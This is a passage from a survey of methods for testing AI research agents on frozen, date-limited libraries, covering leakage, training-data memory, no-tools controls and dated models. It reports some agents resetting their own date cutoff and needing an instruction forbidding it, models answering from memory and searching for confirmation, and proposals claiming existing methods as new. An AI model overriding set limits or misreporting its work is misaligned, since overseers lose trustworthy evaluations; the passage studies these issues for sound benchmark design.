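They correctly conclude that the size of the collection doesn't change which index is better, but for Qwen3-32B the embedding index's lead shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7. Both agents are also weak and make fewer than two searches per question. The experiment gives little idea of how a strong agent's score would change in a collection closer to the size of the web.

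In *SAGE*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built similar collections from research papers. They wrote 1,200 questions in computer science, natural science, healthcare and the humanities. Half are short questions in which the agent has to identify a single paper from clues about its figures, its reference list and details such as the number of authors. The other half are open-ended requests for literature on a topic.

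Each field's collection began with the target papers, a closely related paper for each, and everything those papers cite. Papers published in major journals and conferences in 2020 or later brought the total to about 50,000 per field. The humanities collections stopped at just under 40,000 because fewer papers were available.

The agent DR Tulu identified the right paper for 42.0% of the short questions with web search and 81.2% with the fixed collection and BM25. On the open-ended requests, its score rose from 17.4% to 30.7%. With the fixed collection, it used a different search tool and had far fewer papers to search, which always included the right ones. Its score there is therefore weak evidence of how well it would do on the web. The scoring of short questions was also generous, because an answer counted as correct if the right paper appeared anywhere in its text or citations, and DR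 Tulu gave about 40 references per answer.

BM25 beat both embedding indexes on the short questions in *SAGE* (81.2% against 63.0% and 49.3%), the opposite of the result in BrowseComp-Plus. Hu and colleagues found that DR Tulu searches with strings of keywords, which suit BM25. On the open-ended requests, one embedding index slightly outperformed BM25 (33.0% against 30.7%). Designers therefore can't assume that an index that works well with one collection or agent will suit another.

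Chaganti used a much smaller collection. He took 63 papers on machine learning and language technology from 2025 and gave an agent the title and abstract of each as a research question. The agent had to write a short report with citations, and he compared those citations with the original paper's reference list. The collection contains the 63 papers and everything they cite, 1,062 documents in all, so it can't be missing a paper that the agent should have cited.

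Even so, the agent cited only about 40% of the papers on the reference lists. Chaganti traced most of the missing citations to the search step, which found fewer than half of the listed papers. When he gave the agent the right papers, it cited about 60% of them. The study used one small model that runs on a laptop, so a stronger agent would probably do better.

This collection withholds none of the cited papers, but it also contains the 63 source papers. That does no harm here, because the agent already has each source paper's abstract and only has to find the papers cited in it. If designers reused the collection for a test with a hidden result, the agent could look up the target paper. For each task, designers would have to remove the target paper and any other source papers that cite it.

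### Hindsight selection

A collection built around a target paper still reflects some of what the paper's authors knew, even after the paper is removed. They chose their references after settling on an idea, and usually after seeing the results. Hindsight selection means using such knowledge to decide what the agent can read.

Chen, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction*, take this arrangement furthest. They give a model the references of a published paper and ask it to work out the paper's idea. The list includes only references published before the paper, and leaves out undated ones. Each reference has a label such as "ref-001", with its title and abstract but no journal or conference name. The model proposes five ideas, and other models judge whether each one matches the real paper:

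Match rate = proposed ideas that match the paper ÷ all proposed ideas

The test covers 643 papers in machine learning, astronomy, chemistry, materials science, medicine and physics. No document in the list states the answer, but the list still reveals which papers mattered, and the labels don't prevent this.

The paper by Burns and colleagues, used earlier to work out a cutoff date, shows how this could help. It draws on older studies of noisy labels and on the documentation of GPT-4. A researcher in late 2023 could have read tens of thousands of other machine-learning papers, and few people would have put those two together. A model that receives both in one short list might guess that the project trained GPT-4 on faulty labels, because someone has already picked out the relevant work.

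Even the best single model, Claude Opus 4.8, had an average match rate of only 13.3%, or about two matching ideas in every 15. The average rose to 36.0% when Chen and colleagues had the four best models propose ideas, review one another's proposals and choose winners in a tournament. They had picked those four models by their scores on the same papers, so the rate may be slightly lower on new papers.

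These results can't show how much the selection helped, because every model received the selected list. Another run could add several hundred papers to the references, from the same fields and years, that the target paper doesn't cite. A sharp fall in the match rate would probably mean the model had relied on the selection, although some of the fall could come from having more to read.

A reference list can also leave out useful papers. For the narrow questions in *ScholarCatalyst*, 43.6% of the papers that the researchers marked as catalysts weren't in their own reference lists, including some they hadn't come across at the time. A collection made only from the reference lists would have excluded all of that 43.6%. Such a collection can make a task too easy by pointing the agent to the right papers, but it can also leave out other papers that could lead to the answer.

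Adding thousands of unrelated papers reduces hindsight selection but may not remove it. In both *ScholarCatalyst* and *SAGE*, the added papers date from 2020 or later, so any older paper must have come from the answers or their reference lists. A search for work from 2015 will therefore find few distracting papers. Designers could fix this by matching the added papers to the reference lists by year as well as by field.

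*TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to find the right papers without such help. It uses 72 widely cited surveys of research on language models, which together cite 3,815 papers. Seven commercial agents received only the topic of each survey and searched the live web. The best, based on o3, found 20.92% of the cited papers, and the weakest found 3.15%. In a later test of three newer agents with a reworded topic description, the best found 25.14%, mainly by listing more papers.

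Some of the papers the agents missed may have had good substitutes, because two experts wouldn't write identical reference lists. On the live web, the agents also found the survey that the test came from in 119 of 504 runs. Zhang and colleagues note that finding the survey doesn't change the scores, since a survey isn't on its own list of expected papers. But an agent that opened the survey could have copied its references, so even 20.92% may be higher than the agents would have reached without it.

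A benchmark that includes the reference list skips the search step, at which all these agents did badly. This is reasonable if the designers want to test only what happens after the search. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues gave models the exact papers from each survey and asked them to sort these into categories and subcategories. The experts' categories had 4.86 levels on average, and none of the 70 standard runs went that deep.

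### When the agent already has the right paper

Including the right paper in a collection doesn't ensure that the agent will use it properly. In *RINI*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this without search. They gave models a research idea whose central method already existed and an excerpt from the paper that had introduced that method, then asked for a research proposal. For comparison, the same models wrote proposals with an excerpt from a different paper on the same topic instead.

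Of 175 proposals written with the right excerpt, 137 acknowledged that the earlier paper was relevant, but only 61 credited it with the method. In 71 proposals, a different part of the design was claimed as new, but the same earlier paper had already covered that part in 37 of them. Automated scores for overstated novelty were not clearly better than those of the comparison proposals.

GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly when given all the supporting documents, but this score is a poor guide to performance on research tasks. Each question has a single factual answer, which a model can usually find once it has the right page. To credit earlier work correctly, a model has to compare its own plan with what an earlier paper did and drop a claim to novelty if the two overlap.

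If an agent presents an old idea as new, designers may suspect that the frozen collection left out the paper where it first appeared. They can settle this by checking the search log. If the agent had opened that paper, a larger collection wouldn't have helped. Du and colleagues had a model compare each claim with a passage from the earlier paper before editing the proposal, which corrected 72.2% of the faulty proposals. When a model had the same passage but revised the text directly, it corrected 39.1%.

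### Abstracts and full texts

Abstracts are easier to collect than full papers because scholarly databases provide them in bulk, while many journals charge for the full text. Hu and colleagues used only papers with free PDFs. Chaganti could store the full text of only 656 of his 1,062 documents (62%). For the others, the agent had a title, an abstract and a short extract.

An abstract normally gives a paper's main finding but few details of its method. In the magnesium task, an abstract might mention that the researchers measured depression by questionnaire but omit the cutoff score, so an agent limited to abstracts would have to guess it. Abstracts are more useful for finding related work or checking whether somebody has already tested an idea.

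The closest experiment is in *BrowseComp-Plus*, where agents in the main test saw only the first 512 tokens of each page, slightly more than a typical abstract. For 86.5% of the questions, the answer appeared in that opening text on at least one page. Adding a tool that opened whole documents raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 35.4% to 43.6%. Qwen3-32B improved only from 10.4% to 11.7%, partly because it opened about one document for every four questions.

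The pages in that test came from the general web, and the start of a web page isn't written to summarise the rest. The gain from reading full research papers could be smaller for questions about findings and larger for questions about methods.

Chaganti varied the amount of text on a smaller scale. When his agent was given 400 characters of each paper, about two or three sentences, the cited papers supported 45% of its claims. With 1,500 characters, roughly a whole abstract, they supported 58%. The longer extracts didn't help it cite more of the right papers. The agent's context window was too small to hold many full papers at once, so the study can't show what complete texts would have added.

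Full texts also take more work to check for leaks. A paper from before the cutoff may describe the target study as work in progress, perhaps with an early result in a footnote, and someone who read only the abstract would miss this.

### Repeatability and coverage

Freezing a collection is useful mainly because it lets designers change one thing at a time. The third edition of Bench to the Future had 1,907 questions when FutureSearch described it. The company can run a modified agent on all of them within hours, for about $2,000, and compare its score on each question with the original agent's. This removes much of the variation from differences in question difficulty. In one comparison, the scores differed by 0.010, with a margin of error of only about 0.003.

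This setup let the company test the software around a model separately from the model itself. GPT-5.5 did slightly better with its developer's own agent software than with FutureSearch's, while Claude Opus 4.8 showed no significant difference at the same level of effort. On the live web, changes in the news or the search engine could easily have obscured effects this small.

The newer agents' rise from 20.92% to 25.14% in *TaxoBench* is much harder to interpret, because the wording of the task also changed between the two tests, and the web probably did too. It is not known how much of the rise came from better agents.

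Frozen benchmarks also change when their owners release new versions. A leaderboard from FutureSearch (2026), covering tests from June to August, lists 2,386 questions for the same third edition. There are more yes-or-no questions than before, but numeric questions have fallen from 392 to 371, so the company has apparently removed some questions as well as adding others. Scores are comparable only if they come from the same version.

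Frozen collections make tests repeatable but cover less of the web. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) argues that a small frozen collection no longer matches the web agents ordinarily search, in either its content or how agents interact with it. The researchers propose a filter for live search instead, so they have an interest in this argument. *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents performed about as well with FutureSearch's stored pages as on the live web, across 89 web research tasks. Bosse, Evans and colleagues work at FutureSearch, so they have the opposite interest.

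Both could be right, because the loss depends on how the designers chose the pages. FutureSearch stores tens of thousands of pages for a single question. A general collection can be far larger and still lack what a particular question needs. *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of BrowseComp-Plus that replaces its collection with 553 million documents from ClimbMix, a dataset for training language models. This version has 57 questions instead of the original 830, probably because even a collection of this size rarely contains all the evidence for such obscure questions.

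Many research tasks require material other than papers. In the magnesium task, the agent also needs the survey's data files and codebooks. Designers can add these to the snapshot if they know in advance which ones the agent will want, but an agent with a different and perhaps better plan may need a file that nobody saved. Wang and colleagues deal with gaps by combining an offline archive with live web search, screening the results for information from after the cutoff date. The agent can then find pages that the archive lacks, but the live results may differ from one run to the next.

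## What the model already knows from training

Even a perfect library can't remove what the model learned in training. If designers used the weak-to-strong paper from the worked example as a target and collected only documents from before 9 December 2023, GPT-6 Astra would probably still have read the paper in training, along with more than two years of discussion about it. It could give the right answer without opening any documents. It could also cite suitable earlier papers and run sensible experiments while knowing from the start which result to aim for, and no leak would appear in the logs.

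If the model already learned the target result in training, the test can't show whether the agent is able to discover it. Designers can respond by choosing target papers newer than the model's training data, running the task without tools to see what the model can answer unaided, or using a model trained only on older text. Some instead tell the model to ignore everything it knows from after the cutoff date. This takes almost no effort, but it works badly on the questions that matter most for research.

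### Target papers newer than every model

All 25 target papers in BioStudyBench first appeared between July and September 2026, after the reported knowledge cutoff of every model tested.

Li and colleagues started with 404,019 PubMed records. They traced each paper to its earliest appearance, which ruled out 95 candidates with older preprints. The OpenAI model GPT-6 Luna then selected 2,131 studies that analysed existing data and made a single claim that a program could score. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Sol, tried to predict each finding from the question alone, and the researchers gave lower priority to the findings it predicted correctly. A further review left 35 studies, scientific checks reduced these to 33, and agents could get the data for 25 of them.

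The agent's tools search PubMed and seven other sources, including a register of clinical trials and an archive of old web pages. General web search is off, and the agent's own code can reach only approved sites, such as the government servers that hold the survey data. The tools filter by date and remove forward links and the target paper. They check each date a second time because some sources fill in 1 January 2026 when the month and day are missing, so a paper from August could pass a simple filter.

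After each run, an audit searches two databases, Europe PMC and Crossref, for every identifier the agent came across and flags any document that first appeared after the cutoff. The audit includes papers the agent cited from memory, because a real paper that the tools never returned may have come from training.

The tools returned 8,071 records across 17,429 calls, and none had a date after the cutoff. This is good evidence that the date filter worked as designed, but it doesn't cover the records' contents or the files the agent downloaded directly. The zero also isn't a count of what the audit flagged. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some accessible source could still reveal an answer.

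They also warn that a model may have seen papers published after its reported knowledge cutoff. Developers keep adjusting models after the main training run and may use newer text to do so.

### Running the same task without tools

A no-tools control shows roughly how much a model can answer without doing the research. In BioStudyBench's control, each model received the same questions and answer format as in the runs with tools, but had no data or tools and had to predict every value. Each model attempted all 25 tasks three times under each condition. With tools, it had up to 300 turns and 90 minutes per task.

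| Model | Reported knowledge cutoff | Passed without data or tools | Passed with data and tools | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 50.7% | 94.7% | 44.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | June 2026 | 46.7% | 93.3% | 46.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | 40.0% | 94.7% | 54.7 |
| GLM 5.3 | January 2026 | 26.7% | 81.3% | 54.6 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | November 2025 | 26.7% | 66.7% | 40.0 |
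| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | December 2025 | 25.3% | 76.0% | 50.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18 May 2026 | 24.0% | 74.7% | 50.7 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | September 2025 | 24.0% | 56.0% | 32.0 |

The average gain was 47 points.

The models' training cutoffs don't fit well with the idea that leaked training data let them pass up to half the tasks without data. GPT-6 Luna has a later cutoff than GPT-6 Astra but passed fewer than half as many tasks in the control. With only 25 tasks this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the stronger models were better at predicting results.

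Li and colleagues caution that an agent's gain over its control score doesn't show how many answers it worked out. GPT-6 Astra gained 44 percentage points, but for several reasons this can't show that the agent worked out 44% of the answers.

An agent that fails a task in the control but passes it with tools may have analysed the data correctly, or it may have found the answer in a document that got past the filter. It may instead have read an earlier study that helped it recall a result it couldn't produce unprompted. If it had a rough idea of the published answer, it could have tried several reasonable analyses and reported the one that came closest. A faulty analysis can also give a result inside the paper's confidence interval by luck.

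Subtracting the control score can also understate how many answers the agent properly derived. Suppose a model passes 12 of 25 tasks in the control and 23 with data. The difference is 11, but the agent may have derived all 23 answers, including the 12 it could have guessed.

Some failures with data also contain good analysis. In the magnesium task, GLM 5.3 calculated an odds ratio of 0.922 (0.828 to 1.025), almost exactly the published result, and reported no significant association. But it entered the direction as "negative" in the answer form, and the researchers list this among the failures.

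Comparing individual answers is more informative than the subtraction. With data and tools, the models each corrected 69% to 84% of the claims they had got wrong in the control, and they rarely changed correct ones. On two of the tasks that Li and colleagues illustrate, the models' guesses differed widely without data and converged on the published value with it. Memory alone wouldn't explain this, since the models would have had to remember the value only when they had the data. A leak could still explain it, so designers would also have to check that the agent's code produces the number the agent reported.

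### Findings that a model can guess

The blind guesses used to choose the tasks also show how predictable biomedical findings are. For each of the 2,131 shortlisted papers, GPT-6 Sol saw only a neutrally worded question. It predicted the direction of the result, whether the result was statistically significant, and a number, then stated whether it knew the finding.

| Papers | Direction and significance matched |
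|---|---|
| Significant association (1,673) | 83% |
| No significant association (101) | 16% |

Null findings, those with no significant association, make up only about 6% of the papers in this comparison. A model that always predicts an effect in the most likely direction can therefore do well overall while getting every null finding wrong. GPT-6 Sol predicted a significant effect for 61% of the papers that found none, probably because the published literature it learned from contains far more positive results than null ones.

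If the model had memorised these papers, it would probably have done about as well on the null results as on the others. Its success rate on significant findings was also nearly the same for papers from July (85%), August (82%) and September (83%). If its training had included some text from after the reported cutoff, the July papers should have been easier than the later ones.

The type of data made a larger difference. The model matched 87% of significant findings from NHANES and 93% from CHARLS, a survey of older adults in China. Researchers have used both surveys heavily, so a new study often resembles many older ones. The model matched 62% of significant findings from a group of genetic studies, which vary more in what they compare, though this figure is based on only 58 papers.

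The model may still have relied partly on memory of the papers themselves. It reported not knowing the finding for 1,814 papers, and it matched 81% of the significant findings among them. For another 317 papers it reported being unsure, and it matched 95%. A model's own account of what it knows can't settle whether it had seen traces of those 317 papers or whether they covered more familiar questions.

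Either way, the guesses are a problem for the test, because an agent that correctly reports a predictable result may only be repeating what it expected. Over half of GPT-6 Sol's numerical guesses (52% of 1,313) fell inside the paper's confidence interval, which would satisfy BioStudyBench's rule for a main estimate. The results in the 25 tasks are probably harder to guess than those in the average paper, because the researchers favoured findings that GPT-6 Sol had missed. Randomly chosen papers might produce much higher control scores.

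Null findings, such as the one in the magnesium study, are particularly useful as tasks because a model that relies on prior expectations tends to get them wrong.

### Papers from before and after the knowledge cutoff

Designers can also look for signs that a model remembers papers from training by comparing its results on older and newer papers. *InquiTree* (2026), which tests agents on research steps taken from 30 papers, found that every model except DeepSeek-R1 did worse on papers published after its knowledge cutoff. In Reconstruction, the benchmark in which models infer a paper's idea from its references, the combined models' match rate was 31.1% on papers newer than every model's cutoff, compared with 36.0% overall.

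A fall like this can have other causes. When a model is tested on a newer paper, its training data lacks the answer, but it also contains less about the methods and results that led up to that paper, which a human researcher would have known. The newer papers may also be harder.

A score that doesn't fall after a model's training cutoff doesn't prove that the model had no advantage on earlier dates. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) had GPT-4.1 generate research questions as of various dates, then checked whether later papers answered them. The share answered was about the same before and after the model's June 2024 cutoff, but most of the questions were so broad that knowing about later research would have helped very little.

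A more direct check is to ask the model about the target papers. *IdeaScientist* (2026) did this with five models and 10 papers and found no reliable recall. It still lists possible memorization as a limitation, which is reasonable because a model that fails to describe a paper when asked may still use something from it in a longer task.

### Searching to confirm a remembered answer

An agent with access to search may still answer from what it learned in training. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) ran six models without tools on BrowseComp and three other benchmarks. On BrowseComp, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of questions correctly at least once in four attempts. The average across all six models and four benchmarks was 38.9%. Single-attempt scores would be lower.

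The researchers then gave the models a search tool for the frozen BrowseComp-Plus collection, after removing every document that supported the answers. The average score fell from 26.1% without tools to 6.2% with it, and MiniMax M2.5's score fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. The models could have ignored the useless results and given the same answers as before, so the drop suggests that they did not treat search as just one more source of evidence.

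The researchers found a possible explanation in the search logs. With the full collection, more than half of each model's queries contained key information that had first appeared in its own reasoning, not in a document it had retrieved. This share passed 60% in the later rounds. When a search did return supporting evidence, the four models examined used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. The researchers conclude that the models often guess an answer from memory and search for confirmation, then search without clear direction if they don't find it.

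This reading is reasonable, but the models might do better on the open web. The remaining documents in the experiment included near-matches chosen to mislead, which may have caused some models to change their answers. Searching from a hypothesis is also normal in research. It becomes a problem in a test when the hypothesis is the published answer and the model learned it in training.

The result also undermines the subtraction described earlier. Models with a search tool can drop answers they would have given without one, so the control score may not carry over in full to the run with tools.

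To make memory less useful, the researchers wrote 335 new questions, each depending on at least one obscure fact from the previous 90 days. The facts came from sources such as earthquake records, film databases and lists of software vulnerabilities. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, the 11 models tested scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The paper reports a drop of roughly 25 to 40 points from BrowseComp, but its published scores give a range of about 14 to 36.

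People found the two sets about equally hard, solving 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the new ones, so the loss of remembered answers is a likely cause of the fall. A model could also know less about the background to recent events, which would make its searches less effective.

### Telling the model to forget

A prompted cutoff is an instruction such as "assume your knowledge ends in December 2020". If it worked, designers could test any model on any older paper.

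In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) told DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o to answer as of an earlier date. On questions directly about a later fact, the models gave the answer that fitted the earlier date about 82.5% of the time. For words whose meaning had changed, the instruction shifted the definition towards the older meaning about 70.0% of the time.

It worked only 19.2% of the time when the later fact merely affected the answer. One question asked when the Tokyo Olympics would take place, with a cutoff in 2018. The right answer is 2020, the scheduled year, because nobody in 2018 knew that the pandemic would delay the Games. A model that answers 2021 has used its knowledge of the pandemic, which the question never mentioned.

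Research tasks are closer to this last kind of question. An agent told to work as if it were 2023 may never mention the target paper, but the paper can still influence which hypothesis the agent tries first and which results it treats as reliable.

Models designed to reason at length did better. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 70% to 72% of these indirect questions, depending on the wording of the instruction, and OpenAI's o3 on 48% to 53%. Prompting can help too. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, had models restate the cutoff, recall relevant facts with their dates, or do both before answering. Their best result on indirect questions was 71.2%, up from 61.6% for the same model with the plain instruction. Asking GPT-4o to "think step by step" lowered its score from 50.5% to 25.1%, perhaps because the extra reasoning brought up later facts.

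Most of these models are old, and newer ones may follow the instruction more closely. But even a model that followed it perfectly would have to work out what it would have concluded without the later knowledge. It might avoid the right answer because it recognises that answer as later knowledge, which would make its score too low. Prompted cutoffs reduce the use of later knowledge, but at these success rates they can't replace new target papers.

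### Models trained only on older text

A model trained only on text from before a cutoff date has no later knowledge to ignore. Several research teams have trained such models from scratch, with cutoffs ranging from the nineteenth century to last year.

In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. They sorted web pages by the date a crawler had saved them, so a false date on a page didn't matter, as with pages stored for forecasting tests. Each model has 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and was trained on about 100 billion tokens.

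These models are far too weak to work as research agents. On MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, the three models in the main results scored between 23.1% and 23.7%, while random guessing would give 25%. Other models of about this size also scored close to chance. The 2013 and 2024 models had similar averages across all the tests (39.4 and 41.8), so most of the weakness seems to come from their size and limited training, not from the missing years.

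Models with much earlier cutoffs also lack training data, because little old text exists in digital form. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) compares its model, TypewriterLM, with other models on school science questions (ARC-Easy) and on choosing a sensible continuation of a text (HellaSwag).

| Model | Text up to | Parameters | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
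| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 36.1% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 billion | 50.8% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 65.9% |

Talkie only slightly outperforms GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019. Talkie's two versions scored 20.3 and 22.6 on the knowledge questions in *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2 on the same questions, and Kimi K3 scored 94.4.

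Part of this gap has nothing to do with the cutoff. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained an otherwise identical model on modern web text with the same amount of computing. The modern model did better on average, but removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved its lead. Poor transcription of scanned texts explains some of the rest. In a separate experiment, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old texts learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions.

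Training a model on old text doesn't always keep out later knowledge either. Talkie's answers correctly named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and included some details of the Second World War, probably because modern introductions and misdated documents had entered its training data. Levine and colleagues also used a current Claude model to judge Talkie's answers while training it to converse, which they say inevitably shaped its behaviour.

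Dated models are still useful for measuring how much hindsight helps on simple tasks. Yan and colleagues used theirs to rate 61,290 news headlines as good, bad or neutral for a company's share price. When a model trained only on earlier years rated each headline, a one-standard-deviation rise in the rating was associated with a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher. With the 2024 model, which had seen text from later years, the difference was 0.330 points. Most of the predictive power therefore remained without hindsight, at least in this task.

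He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, describe the accuracy of their models, which are trained only on text from before a cutoff date, as a conservative lower bound. A discovery test using such a model would also give a lower bound, because a stronger model with the same cutoff might succeed where a weak one failed. If the weak model did reach the target result, memory couldn't explain it, provided the training data contained nothing from after the cutoff.

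Smaller dated models could also improve search within a frozen collection of papers. *SciTBERT* (2026) describes a family of models for scientific text, one for each year from 2013 to 2025. These models turn text into numbers and can't run a research task, but they might be adapted to rank the papers without a modern model's knowledge of which ideas later succeeded.

### How post-cutoff tasks expire

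New target papers are the most practical of these options for a research agent that needs a capable model, but they work only for a limited time. Designers can keep a BioStudyBench task's documents, data and scoring exactly the same, but in a year developers will probably have trained new models on text that includes the target paper. A pass could then result from that training rather than from the agent's research.

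Li and colleagues expect the separation to end once models' knowledge cutoffs pass September 2026. It will end sooner for some tasks, because a model with a cutoff at the end of July could have been trained on any target paper from that month. July accounts for 913 of the 2,131 shortlisted papers.

Recent facts can quickly become part of a model's training data. The LiveBrowseComp paper came out in May 2026, and its questions depend on facts from the 90 days before the researchers built the set. Claude Opus 5.5 has a reported cutoff of June 2026, so its training data may already include those facts. The researchers keep archived versions of the benchmark, but the questions in them still become dated.

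Testing a model without tools can give an early warning that it learned some answers in training. If earlier models scored below 2% without tools and a new one scores 15%, its search score is no longer comparable with theirs. A low score without tools doesn't rule out the problem, since a model may recall an answer only after a search result prompts it.

The lasting solution is to keep making new tasks, and Li and colleagues designed their selection process to be rerun for each generation of models. But a new set may be easier or harder than the last, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better agent. Designers can check whether the difficulty changed by running an older model on the new tasks, since papers published too late for the latest model's training data are also missing from the older model's. This requires the older model to still be available, and its search tools must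 cover a longer stretch of literature missing from its training data.

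## How much of real research a dated library preserves

A dated library contains only documents from before the cutoff date. Even if it excludes every copy of the answer, it can be a poor substitute for the real literature. A realistic library lets the agent find, read and use what a researcher would have had at that date. An agent with only abstracts can find a paper but cannot read its methods section. Full papers without their code and data let the agent learn what the researchers did, but may not let it repeat the work.

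Dated libraries often lack code as well as full texts. Without a paper's code, which can settle details the text leaves out, an agent has to rebuild the method from the description and may end up comparing its own idea with a badly built baseline. A strict cutoff also removes many data pages, which carry definitions, corrections and notes on known errors, and many forum posts, where people report software bugs and results that didn't hold up. In alignment research, some original work appears only as forum posts. A frozen snapshot also prevents agents from fetching anything extra, whereas Gusev and Bernal Neira gave their agents papers and tools and let them get more.

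A small collection also removes much of the work of searching a large, noisy literature. Vuong and colleagues used their own search software, CORE, to test the same three models on both BrowseComp-Plus and the much larger version described earlier.

| Model | Correct with 100,195 documents (830 questions) | Correct with 553 million documents (57 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.9% | 68.4% |
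| Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B-A3B | 80.1% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 87.1% | 35.1% |

GPT-5.4 also searched more, about 27 times per question instead of 17. Accuracy may have fallen partly because the 57 remaining questions were harder than the average of the original 830. But the larger collection repeats many facts in several documents, which should make those facts easier to find.

The choice of search software also mattered more in the large collection. With GPT-5.4, CORE beat another system, OpenResearcher, by 3.5 percentage points on the small collection and by 12.3 points (seven questions) on the large one. A test on a small collection may therefore make two agents look about equally good at searching when one would do much better in practice.

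### Proving theorems from abstracts

ResearchProofBench gives agents access to only a small part of the earlier literature. Miao and colleagues ask agents to prove 51 results (28 theorems, 20 lemmas and 3 propositions) from 24 papers, mainly on optimization. The agent gets the statement to prove, the definitions it needs and one search tool, which covers only arXiv. For each paper it finds, the tool returns the title, abstract, basic details and a link that the agent can't open. If a search finds nothing, the tool doesn't search the live web instead.

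Having only abstracts is a severe restriction for proofs. To use a known theorem, a mathematician has to check that each of its conditions holds in the new setting. Abstracts rarely list all the conditions, so the agent must recall them from training or prove the theorem on its own.

The benchmark has 331 hidden checkpoints, between 6 and 17 per task, for the steps that a proof should establish. GPT-6 Astra graded the proofs without knowing which system had written them. Miao and colleagues report three measures:

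- Proof Score, out of 100, gives partial credit for each checkpoint and deducts points for further gaps.
- Weighted obligation completion is the share of the checkpoints, by weight, that the proof establishes in full.
- Complete proof rate is the share of tasks in which the agent proved the whole result, by any valid route.

They ran PACE, their agent built on GPT-5.6 Sol, once on every task under each of three kinds of access:

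| Access | Tasks | Proof Score | Weighted obligation completion | Complete proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No web | 51 | 70.28 | 54.55% | 18 (35.29%) |
| Frozen abstracts | 51 | 75.16 | 60.75% | 20 (39.22%) |
| Live web | 51 | 80.82 | 68.90% | 29 (56.86%) |

Abstracts improved all three measures, but they added only two complete proofs, which could easily be due to chance. The agent's software made a larger difference. With the same frozen abstracts, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59.25 and completed 11 proofs from a simple prompt, while PACE scored 75.16 and completed 20.

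The agent completed 29 proofs with the live web, compared with 20 using the frozen abstracts. Chance is a less likely explanation for this gap, though how unlikely depends on how many tasks the agent completed only with the frozen abstracts. If it completed 13 tasks only with the live web and 4 only with the frozen abstracts, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 5% of the time. The evidence would be stronger if fewer than 4 tasks were completed only with the frozen abstracts.

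Even if the gap is real, its cause is unclear. The live web can supply the published proofs, as Miao and colleagues warn, but also later papers, full texts and sources outside arXiv. Access to abstracts raised the Proof Score by 4.9 points and added two complete proofs. Moving from abstracts to the live web raised the score by a further 5.7 points and added nine more complete proofs, so the live web seems to have helped mainly by turning partial proofs into complete ones. Either a copy of the published proof or the exact statement of an older theorem that fills the one remaining gap would do that.

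For the frozen runs, the reviewers record whether a retrieved passage supplied a definition, a usable result, a method that still needed working out, or the requested answer. Labeling the live runs the same way would show how many of the extra proofs drew on a published solution. The researchers could also add a run in which the agent reads the full text of the arXiv versions that the cutoff already allows. The target papers would still be unavailable, so any improvement over reading only abstracts would be a fair estimate of what the agent loses without full texts.

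### An early experiment with dated search

In *Measuring temporal effects of agent knowledge by date-controlled tool use*, Xian, Cui and colleagues (2025) hid half or three-quarters of the words in the abstracts of well-known scientific breakthroughs and had agents fill them in. The agents could search Google with a date cutoff, set to various years before and after each breakthrough was published, but saw only the short extracts in the search results. The researchers scored how close each completed abstract was in meaning to the original, where 1 is a perfect match.

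The table shows the lowest and highest scores across three cutoffs when half the words were hidden. The incomplete abstracts scored about 0.66 before the agents added anything.

| Model | Papers from 2003 | Papers from 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.677–0.764 | 0.659–0.779 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.886–0.889 | 0.833–0.879 |
| GPT-4o | 0.911–0.944 | 0.912–0.928 |

Changing the cutoff moved GPT-3.5 Turbo's score by up to 0.12 but GPT-4o's by no more than about 0.03. Xian and colleagues conclude that more capable models are less sensitive to the date of the search.

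A likely reason for the cutoff's small effect is that the models' training data covered these papers, which all came out years before the models did. One abstract described the discovery of the Denisovans, an extinct group of humans. With the search limited to before 2008, the agent found nothing useful, only a place name and a surname. It reasoned that the discovery wasn't known at that date, then filled in the abstract from its training. The small effect therefore doesn't show that the dated library contained enough information, because the model may not have needed it.

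Xian and colleagues also found that agents tended to reset the date themselves, so they had to add an instruction forbidding this. Designers should set the cutoff somewhere the agent can't change it.

When the cutoff was later than the paper's publication date, a search could return the paper's abstract. The scores therefore reflect both how much background the agent had and whether it could look up the answer.

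### Separating lost realism from leakage

The difference between live and frozen runs in ResearchProofBench combines the effect of removing leaked answers with the effect of losing useful evidence. The same is true of the drop in SciConBench scores, since the filter may have removed useful evidence along with the leaks. Designers can separate the two effects by adding a set of questions that have no public answer.

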